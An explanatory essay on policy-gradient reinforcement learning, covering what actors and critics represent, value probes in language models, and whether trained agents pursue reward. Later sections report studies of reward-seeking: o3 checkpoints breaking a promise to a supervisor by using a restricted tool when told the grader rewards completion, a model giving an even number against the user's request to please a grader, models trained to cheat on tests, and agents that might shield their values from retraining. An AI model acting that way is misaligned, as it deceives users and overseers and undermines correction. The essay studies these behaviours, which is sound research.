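Finding reward information in an actor also does not show that reinforcement learning put it there. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object, with a reward that rose as the gripper came closer. Some policy networks received camera images, and others received compressed codes from a separate network that had already learned to reconstruct such images. After training, both kinds of policy network gave similar features to observations with similar rewards. But a policy network with random weights did the same when it received the compressed codes, probably because the codes recorded where the gripper was, which largely determines the reward. Probing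 studies therefore need an untrained network as a control. McInroe and colleagues judged the similarity by eye from plots, and their actor and critic shared most of their layers, so the experiment provides little evidence about separate actors.

### Predicting values or predicting advantages

Two earlier papers drew apparently opposite conclusions about whether an actor should learn to predict value. Both used Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels.

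In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained the actor to predict value. Their algorithm, PPG, alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains a separate actor and critic. In the auxiliary phase, the actor learns to predict returns through an extra output, while a KL penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were. These predictions are used only to train the actor's features, a step the paper calls distillation. PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game.

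Raileanu and Fergus kept the critic's gradients out of the actor. In their algorithm, DAAC, the actor has an extra output that predicts the advantage of the action taken. They expected this actor to generalise better than one that predicts value, which may memorise how long each game level takes. In one level of Ninja, a PPO agent's value estimates rose almost linearly over the episode, while DAAC's advantage estimates showed no clear trend. A second version, IDAAC, adds training that removes information about the time remaining from the actor's features.

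Each algorithm was trained on 200 levels per game and tested on new levels. The table gives average scores over all 16 games, with PPO's score set to 100.

| Algorithm | Extra training for the actor's features | Training game levels | New game levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Predicting value, in a shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Predicting value, in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Predicting advantages | 131.0 | 162.3 |
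| IDAAC | Predicting advantages and hiding time remaining | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC and IDAAC did best on new game levels, as Raileanu and Fergus predicted. But PPG's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that value gradients make an actor overfit. PPG adds a phase of training the actor with value gradients, yet it beat PPO by half on new levels and had the best training score.

Raileanu and Fergus also found that, on four games, a version of DAAC whose actor predicted value instead of the advantage did worse on new levels, as did a shared network that predicted both. When they trained PPO agents with shared networks on between 200 and 10,000 levels, the agents that saw more levels did better on new ones but predicted value less accurately. Raileanu and Fergus interpret this as a trade-off between generalisation and accurate value prediction. This result is weaker evidence for their view,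 because the number of levels could explain both trends. A larger set is harder to memorise, which makes value harder to predict, and it also gives the policy more varied practice.

### Four measurements on 16 games

Garcin and colleagues measured what the features contain. They trained PPO, PPG and DCPG on all 16 games, each with a shared network and with separate ones. DCPG, from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is a close variant of PPG that trains its critic on delayed value targets. After training, they estimated how much information the features carried about

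- which of the 200 training game levels the agent was in,
- the return that followed,
- the action taken, given the features before and after it, and
- the next state's features, given the current ones.

The table shows how the amounts changed for PPO when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Game level | −20% | +35% |
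| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Action taken | +23% | −48% |
| Successive states | −96% | +324% |

Three of the four rows fit the theory. A critic has to predict how the rest of the episode will go, so it benefits from recognising the game level and from features that track the episode's progress. An actor needs features that distinguish between choices, and these can change abruptly from one step to the next. In the assembly-line example, the actor's best representation contains no information about its next state, because whether one part is defective is independent of whether the next one is.

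Separate networks also performed better, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters, so the gain doesn't come from size alone. Some of it may come from the training schedule. The shared network was trained for three passes over each batch of data on both tasks, while the separate actor was trained for one and the separate critic for nine. Cobbe and colleagues had found that one pass is about optimal for a separate actor.

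Surprisingly, the value row shows that the separate actor's features carried 37% more information about value than the shared network's, even though the shared network was trained to predict value and the separate actor was not.

### How the critic changes the data

Features can't contain more information about value than the observations they come from, and the policy determines which observations the agent collects. In the two-room game with free doors, an agent that chooses each door half the time gets 1 bit about value from seeing which room it has entered. An agent that goes left 99 times in 100 gets only 0.08 bits on average, because it nearly always sees the same room. An actor that always recognises the room would therefore have much higher mutual information between its features and value under the first policy than under the second, even though its features are the same.

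Garcin and colleagues therefore also estimated the fraction of the available information that the features retain.

| Fraction retained in PPO | Shared network | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 89.3% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| Game level | 65.2% | 52.3% | 88.4% |

The separate actor kept about as large a share of the available information about value as the shared network, which was trained to predict value. The difference is well within the margin of error. If the share stayed the same while the amount rose by 37%, the observations must have carried roughly a third more information about value. The agent can't choose its game level, so the available information about the level hardly changes. The separate actor kept 52.3% of that information, compared with 65.2% for the shared network, and this drop accounts for the whole 20% decrease in the amount kept.

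In separate PPO, the critic affects the actor only through the advantage estimates. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways this could raise the actor's value information. The critic might lead the policy to observations that carry more information about value, or training on the advantages might make the actor better at extracting it. The unchanged fraction is evidence against the second explanation, at least for PPO. They couldn't test that explanation for PPG or DCPG, which train the actor to predict value directly.

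To test the first explanation, they gave the critic an additional task, MICo, which makes distances between its features reflect differences in value. In most cases, the observations the agent collected then contained more information about value. When the additional task was instead to predict the environment's dynamics, the observations contained more information about actions. So the critic's training affects which data the agent collects.

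The paper attributes this influence to the critic's role as a baseline. Despite the apparent conflict with the baseline identity, even a valid baseline can affect the outcome when training takes finite steps. The critic's predictions also replace some of the later rewards, which can bias the update. The measurements don't separate these two effects.

A simpler possible explanation for the rise in value information between shared and separate PPO is that separate networks produced better policies, which can make returns more predictable. If an agent always reaches the goal in Ninja, its return depends only on how long it takes, whereas the return of an agent that often dies depends partly on luck. This can't explain the MICo result, because adding MICo to the critic raised the value information in the observations while generally lowering scores. In PPO, also training the actor to predict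 advantages reduced the value information in the observations and sharply improved performance.

### Why distilling values can help

Garcin and colleagues also propose a way to resolve the earlier conflict. PPO with a shared network trains on value after every batch of experience. In their experiments, PPG trained the actor on value only once every 32 policy phases, but it used the data from all 32 together and made four times as many value updates to the actor overall. When they varied the amount of data in the auxiliary phase, the actor held more information about value and performed better only when the data was large and diverse. The extra updates mainly added information about the game level.

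This makes sense if an actor can learn two kinds of value information. On a small batch, it can predict value by recognising the background of a short game level, but that doesn't help in a new level. On a large, varied batch, it does better to learn something that holds in every level, such as how close a visible goal is. Raileanu and Fergus would then be right that value gradients can harm a shared PPO network, and Cobbe and colleagues would be right that value is a useful training target under better conditions. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) had already concluded that PPG succeeds because of the diversity of its data and the penalty that keeps the policy stable. Earlier explanations had credited reusing data for value training and the long intervals between auxiliary phases.

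Value may not be a uniquely useful target for the actor to predict. Garcin and colleagues found that training the actor to predict the environment's dynamics tended to help PPG and DCPG, which use large batches for their auxiliary training, but not PPO. Randomly altering the images, which also makes the data more diverse, helped all three. Predicting advantages made no noticeable difference, so DAAC's success may owe more to its separate networks than Raileanu and Fergus thought. Garcin and colleagues suggest that an actor benefits from learning almost anything that holds across game levels.

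On its own, the amount of information an actor retains about the game level is a poor guide to performance. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's returns on training levels and on new ones is at most proportional to the square root of this information. A 20% decrease in information lowers this upper limit by about 11%, but the actual gap may not shrink. PPG's separate actor retained 75.5% of the available information about the level, more than the 65.2% in shared PPO, although PPG does much better on new levels.

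The estimates are uncertain because they come from only 4,096 time steps per agent and a method that infers information from the distances between neighbouring points. The method sometimes underestimates how much information an image contains, which makes the retained fractions too high, and the paper caps them at 100%. Garcin and colleagues did not measure an untrained network, so we don't know how much value information one would retain from the same images. They also did not alter the features that carry value information, so it is unclear whether the actor used them.

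### Predicting success from a language model's features

GRPO uses the group mean to estimate the absolute return from a prompt, which is the model's chance of answering correctly. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates this chance from the model's *hidden states*, the features it computes at each token.

POISE uses a linear probe that takes as input the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of its reasoning, along with three measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The method samples two responses to each prompt and trains the probe to predict one response's reward from the features of the other. The probe therefore learns how likely the model is to solve the problem, not whether a particular response is right.

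Choi and colleagues first compared the probe with a separate critic as large as the language model. They trained both on the same responses and checked their predictions against the model's success rate over eight attempts at new problems. The probe was about as accurate as the critic, and often more accurate. The tests included mathematics, programming, software tool use and instruction following, on four models with up to 120 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, because the probe had access to a response and the critic had only the prompt.

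POISE then uses the probe's predictions as the baseline in reinforcement learning. A baseline must not depend on the sampled action, so POISE computes each response's baseline from the other response's features, which are independent of the first response given the prompt. The effect of this requirement is visible in the table, which compares POISE with other versions by Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

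| Baseline | Responses per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 25.8 |
| Probe on the same response | 1 | 40.7 |
| Probe on the prompt only | 1 | 47.5 |
| Separate critic, with PPO | 1 | 49.3 |
| Probe on the other response (POISE) | 2 | 50.1 |

The model scored nearly seven points lower when it was trained with a probe that reads the response than with one that reads only the prompt, even though the first probe has more information. If the hidden states indicate that a response is going well, that probe raises the baseline for the response, which cancels part of the reward the response should have received.

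Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model's weights, so no value loss reaches the actor. Choi and colleagues checked the probe every 40 steps on Qwen3-4B and found that its accuracy didn't decline as the model improved. On-policy training with a valid baseline gives the actor no incentive to represent a prompt's difficulty, but evidently it doesn't remove that information either.

The information probably comes from earlier training, because POISE also worked on a version of OLMo 3 from just before its developers applied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model's average score was 1.6 points higher with POISE than with the other response's reward as the baseline, so the probe must have found something useful in the features. However, the probe was trained after reinforcement learning had begun, so this isn't a clean before-and-after control. POISE also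 only reads the hidden states, so the model may not use the information in them when it writes an answer.

### Value neurons and step-by-step progress

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the individual coordinates of the hidden state that carry this information. They trained a small neural network as a probe to predict success, then removed the inputs it weighted least. The probe stayed about as accurate with fewer than 1% of the coordinates. They call the remaining coordinates *value neurons*.

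The probe's predictions before the model starts to answer are moderately good. The paper scores them by the chance that a problem the model solves gets a higher prediction than one it fails, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged 0.67, a linear probe on the whole hidden state averaged 0.60, and asking the model how confident it was averaged 0.52. But the length of the question alone averaged 0.62, and it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. A probe could achieve much of this accuracy from simple properties of the question. At the end of the response, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8, though by then the probe could also use signs of whether the answer was right.

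The researchers also estimated how much each paragraph of a response changed the chance of success. They did this by letting the model finish the response many times from just before the paragraph and from just after it. When the only reward comes at the end and there is practically no discounting, this change is the paragraph's advantage. A second probe predicted these changes, again from a small set of coordinates, which the paper calls *dopamine neurons*.

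In a test of the second probe, it selected one of four candidate paragraphs at each step of a solution. Average accuracy across three models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random selection. The hidden states therefore contain information about advantages as well as absolute return. But the probe uses hidden states from after the model has written a paragraph, so the result doesn't show that the model compares possible paragraphs before choosing one.

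Xu and colleagues altered the features of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, by setting 1% of the coordinates in a single layer to zero. They then measured its accuracy on MATH500. The table gives averages over four early layers.

| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random | 74.6% |
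| Most useful to a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |

In one of these layers, removing the value neurons lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% but had little effect on two tests of factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

The value neurons matter for reasoning, but this doesn't establish that the model uses its estimate of success. Setting a coordinate to zero removes all the information it carries, and a coordinate that helps predict success may also carry information about the problem itself. Reasoning may also be easier to disrupt than recall, because one error early in a long solution can spoil the rest. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that probes trained on different responses might select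 different coordinates, and that some value neurons may simply be coordinates with unusually large activations. Removing four other kinds of unusual coordinates or weights did much less damage, which makes the second concern less serious but doesn't rule it out.

Value neurons also appeared in similar positions in two models that different groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model. The overlap was greater than chance, which we would expect if both models had inherited these features from the base model, but also if reinforcement learning tends to produce the same features whenever it starts from the same weights.

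A more specific test would change the estimate of success without changing the rest of the hidden state. An experimenter could raise the estimate on a hard question and check whether the model becomes more likely to answer instead of declining. If the model uses the estimate to make that choice, the difference between the logits for answering and declining should change.

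## What the result says about an agent's goals

Policy-gradient training changes an agent so that it earns more reward. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the post on mode collapse, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that this doesn't mean a trained agent wants reward. The baseline identity keeps much of the information about reward from the actor, which supports only part of his argument.

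### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't plan with a model of the environment.

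In these methods, reward weights the policy's updates, and the policy network need not receive the reward as an input. In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the habits that led to it, such as reaching for trash that comes into view. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, and it could then press the button itself. But Turner sees no reason it would, because no earlier press strengthened a decision made to get the button pressed.

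Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this does not mean it selects agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue other things.

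Turner expects generally intelligent agents to value reward somewhat, but not as their main aim. In November 2022 he corrected the essay, where he had originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that preceded it. He acknowledged that this is not true of policy gradients in general. In the gold room, for example, finding 8 coins makes the agent less likely to open that chest again if the algorithm subtracts V = 9.

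### What baseline invariance adds

Turner's argument doesn't depend on the baseline identity. Even if an algorithm's updates depended on absolute return, as they can with off-policy data, reward would still weight the updates, and the policy wouldn't have to seek reward.

The identity implies a limit on what an actor can learn from on-policy training. If the environment assigns the actor to one of two rooms by coin toss, training cannot teach it to prefer the room with more reward.

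The identity doesn't rule out an actor becoming a reward optimizer. An agent that cares only about reward also chooses by comparing actions, and adding 1000 coins to every outcome wouldn't change any of its choices. So finding that an actor had no information about absolute return would not be evidence against its being a reward optimizer. A reward optimizer needs only information about which action leads to more reward, and the advantages contain it.

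### Three roles of reward

Much of the disagreement about whether agents seek reward comes from using one word for three things.

- **An input to the policy.** The agent may observe its reward, for instance as a score on the screen or as the history of rewards that Byrd and colleagues gave their policies.
- **A weight on updates.** The training program uses the reward to decide how far to change the policy, and in which direction.
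- **A part of the world that the policy can model.** A test suite, a reward model or a person with a button determines which actions training reinforces, and the policy may learn to predict what they favour.

The baseline identity concerns only the weight and doesn't limit what a policy does with rewards it can observe. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the rewarding lever changes from one episode to the next. A policy that observes its last reward can learn to stay with a lever that gave a reward and leave one that didn't. REINFORCE will favour this rule because it collects more reward than always pulling the same lever. The policy then uses the rewards it observes to choose actions within each episode, even after training has stopped.

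The identity also doesn't prevent a policy from modelling its grader, and in some tasks the advantages reinforce doing so. Suppose automated tests score half of a model's programming tasks, and a judge who looks only at style scores the rest. Plain, correct code earns 1 from the tests and 0 from the judge, and elegant code with a bug earns the reverse. A model that can't tell which grader it faces earns 0.5 on average whichever it writes, while one that can tell earns 1. As with the gold and copper rooms, the better action depends on something the actor has to recognise. Training would still not teach the model how generous each grader is, unless the model could choose its grader.

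Modelling a grader is different from seeking its approval. A model may use the tests as a clue to what the user wants, just as a student reads a marking scheme to find out what an essay question means.

### Objections and replies

In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first over time. The two would do equally well only if the reward matched task completion perfectly, which in practice it never quite does.

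To test this objection, suppose that in each one-step episode a policy follows the rule "do what scores best" with probability k and the rule "complete the task" otherwise. The derivative of the expected return with respect to k is the average difference in reward between the two rules. If the rules choose the same action in every state the policy visits, k doesn't change. If the grader has a flaw in one episode in 100, where the scoring rule earns 1 and the task rule earns 0, the derivative is 0.01, so the expected update increases k, as Christiano predicts.

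Turner's reply relies mainly on exploration. In the same example, if k starts at 0.001, the policy exploits the flaw about once in 100,000 episodes. A shorter training run may never sample it, and then no update can reinforce it. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that small mismatches may be everywhere. A model trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by predicting the rating. If the scoring rule earned an extra 0.01 in every episode, the derivative would again be 0.01, but the policy would earn the extra reward once in 1,000 episodes instead of once in 100,000.

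Wei Dai, another commenter, described how the first role of reward could lead an agent to seek reward. If the agent receives its reward as an input, a curious agent may notice that the number responds to its behaviour and consider whether to raise it. A small change that made it more inclined to do so would increase its expected reward, so training would push it that way. Quintin Pope replied that there is no such push if the agent never tries to raise its reward. Matthew Gray disagreed, because a network might already have some parameter that affects how strongly it pursues reward. Both can be right, because such a parameter receives an update if changing it would change the probabilities of actions the agent actually samples and those actions differ in how well they turn out. Turner added that if an agent already takes the rewarded action out of habit, a reward-seeking motive can improve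 little.

Turner also expects a capable agent to protect the values it has. The agent could foresee that deceiving people for approval would train it to care about approval, and so avoid trying deception, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Daniel Filan doubted this, since training in a varied environment should reward trying new things. Turner thought agents would learn to try new things except where they expected their values to change for the worse. Neither had experiments to settle the question.

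Other critics questioned how much of the essay was new. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk said that their earlier paper on learned optimisation had already distinguished what a system is trained on from what it pursues. Turner replied that researchers who accept the distinction still forget it when they reason, and that calling reward an "objective" encourages the mistake. Richard Ngo instead argued that if agents come to value reward as a means to other ends, some will plausibly value it for itself, because the line between the two is blurred, at least in people.

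The argument is weakest for language models, whose pretraining Turner said he had not yet tried to analyse. His robot starts training with no thoughts about the button, so there are none to reinforce, but a language model has already read about graders, tests and reward. The post *demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* accepts Turner's account of how reward shapes a model, but suggests that a model may recognise a training task from its context and use what it learned in pretraining to guess what will score well. If so, k in the simple example would start well above 0.001.

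### Evidence that models represent their graders

Recent studies find that language models represent how they are graded, and do so more as training continues. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that explicit reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during part of the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model o3, before any safety training. The increase also appeared on tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer overall.

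Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looked for such representations in the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5. It found them mostly in programming tasks where the grader was easy to exploit, and the model's text usually did not mention grading. In a somewhat different version of the model, the representations became more common during training. When the researchers suppressed them, the model earned less reward and showed fewer presentation habits that graders seemed to encourage, such as saying it had followed the instructions, but the content of its solutions changed little. The representations were much less active in ordinary use. The model's knowledge of its grader therefore affected its behaviour, but the effects Anthropic found were mainly on style.

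Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models side with the grader when it disagrees with someone else. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one behaviour and the company's leadership the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If each behaviour is more common in the copy that believes the grader prefers it, the model's beliefs about the grader are influencing what it does. Teaching the model only what the grader prefers would give ambiguous results, since it might infer that users want the same thing.

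In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often two checkpoints from o3's training, neither of which had received safety training, broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
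| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The grader's influence also rose during training when averaged over 14 programming evaluations that used neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side.

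These results are evidence for the third role of reward, but they don't show that the models are reward optimizers in Turner's sense. A model that breaks its promise also completes its task, so the test shows whether the model sides with the grader or the leadership, but not whether it pursues reward or task completion. In one transcript that comes closer to separating the last two, a user asked for an odd number, stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

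Cheating on a task isn't proof of reward-seeking either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that a model may learn to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. Still, the grader's average influence was 86 percentage points for a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat, compared with 33 for the original.

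### The coin at the end of the game level

A policy can also learn to pursue something that was merely correlated with reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

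In training, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would have been equal at every step. They would therefore have produced the same absolute returns, action values and advantages, so no update could favour one goal over the other. This ambiguity goes beyond the one between reward functions that differ by potential shaping. The baseline did not cause it, because an actor that received every absolute return would have been no better informed about which goal its designers meant.

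A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why the success rate alone can mislead. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a comparison agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it passed the coin and kept moving to the right.

Changing the training data removes the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training game levels made agents pursue it much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. Once the coin can lie away from the end, an agent that runs past it misses the reward, and the advantages distinguish the two goals.

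The same problem arises for more complicated motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of system that could earn the maximum reward in training. One seeks reward, one behaves well to gain influence for a long-term goal, and one has a mix of drives that each work in particular situations. If the grader has flaws, a system with the motives its developers intended may earn less than any of these.

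### When the actor and critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to have learned that being next to the final wall means a reward is close.

They then made the final wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. If the actor had shared the critic's apparent goal, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The researchers concluded that the actor had learned to move right, whereas the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

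The difference makes sense given what the actor and critic each had to learn. As in Ninja, the actor could do well in training just by going right, while the critic had to predict how soon the reward would come, and the wall was a good sign of that. Neither had encountered the situation beyond the wall in training. The critic's estimate also couldn't stop the agent there, because a PPO actor doesn't use its critic when it chooses an action.

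### Inferring a goal from a value estimate

A critic's estimate is evidence about expected return. If a critic assigns 100.5 to room A and 1.5 to room B, an inspector can't conclude from those values alone that the agent wants to be in room A, because the critic would assign the same values whether the agent chose its room or the environment assigned it. In the second case, no update taught the actor to prefer either room, so someone who later adds doors to the game can't predict from the critic which one the actor will take.

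If the agent did choose between the doors during training, the inspector has a better argument. In that case, the difference of 99 weighted the actor's updates, so a well-trained actor should take the door to room A in situations like those in training. But the inspector can't tell from the critic's two numbers whether the actor does so because it seeks coins, because it likes something else about room A, or because it always goes left.

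To find out which, the inspector could keep the coins visible from the corridor, swap the rooms behind the doors, and then swap the coins between the rooms. An actor that always goes left would still go left after both swaps. One drawn to the room would change doors only after the first swap, and one that seeks coins would change doors after each swap.
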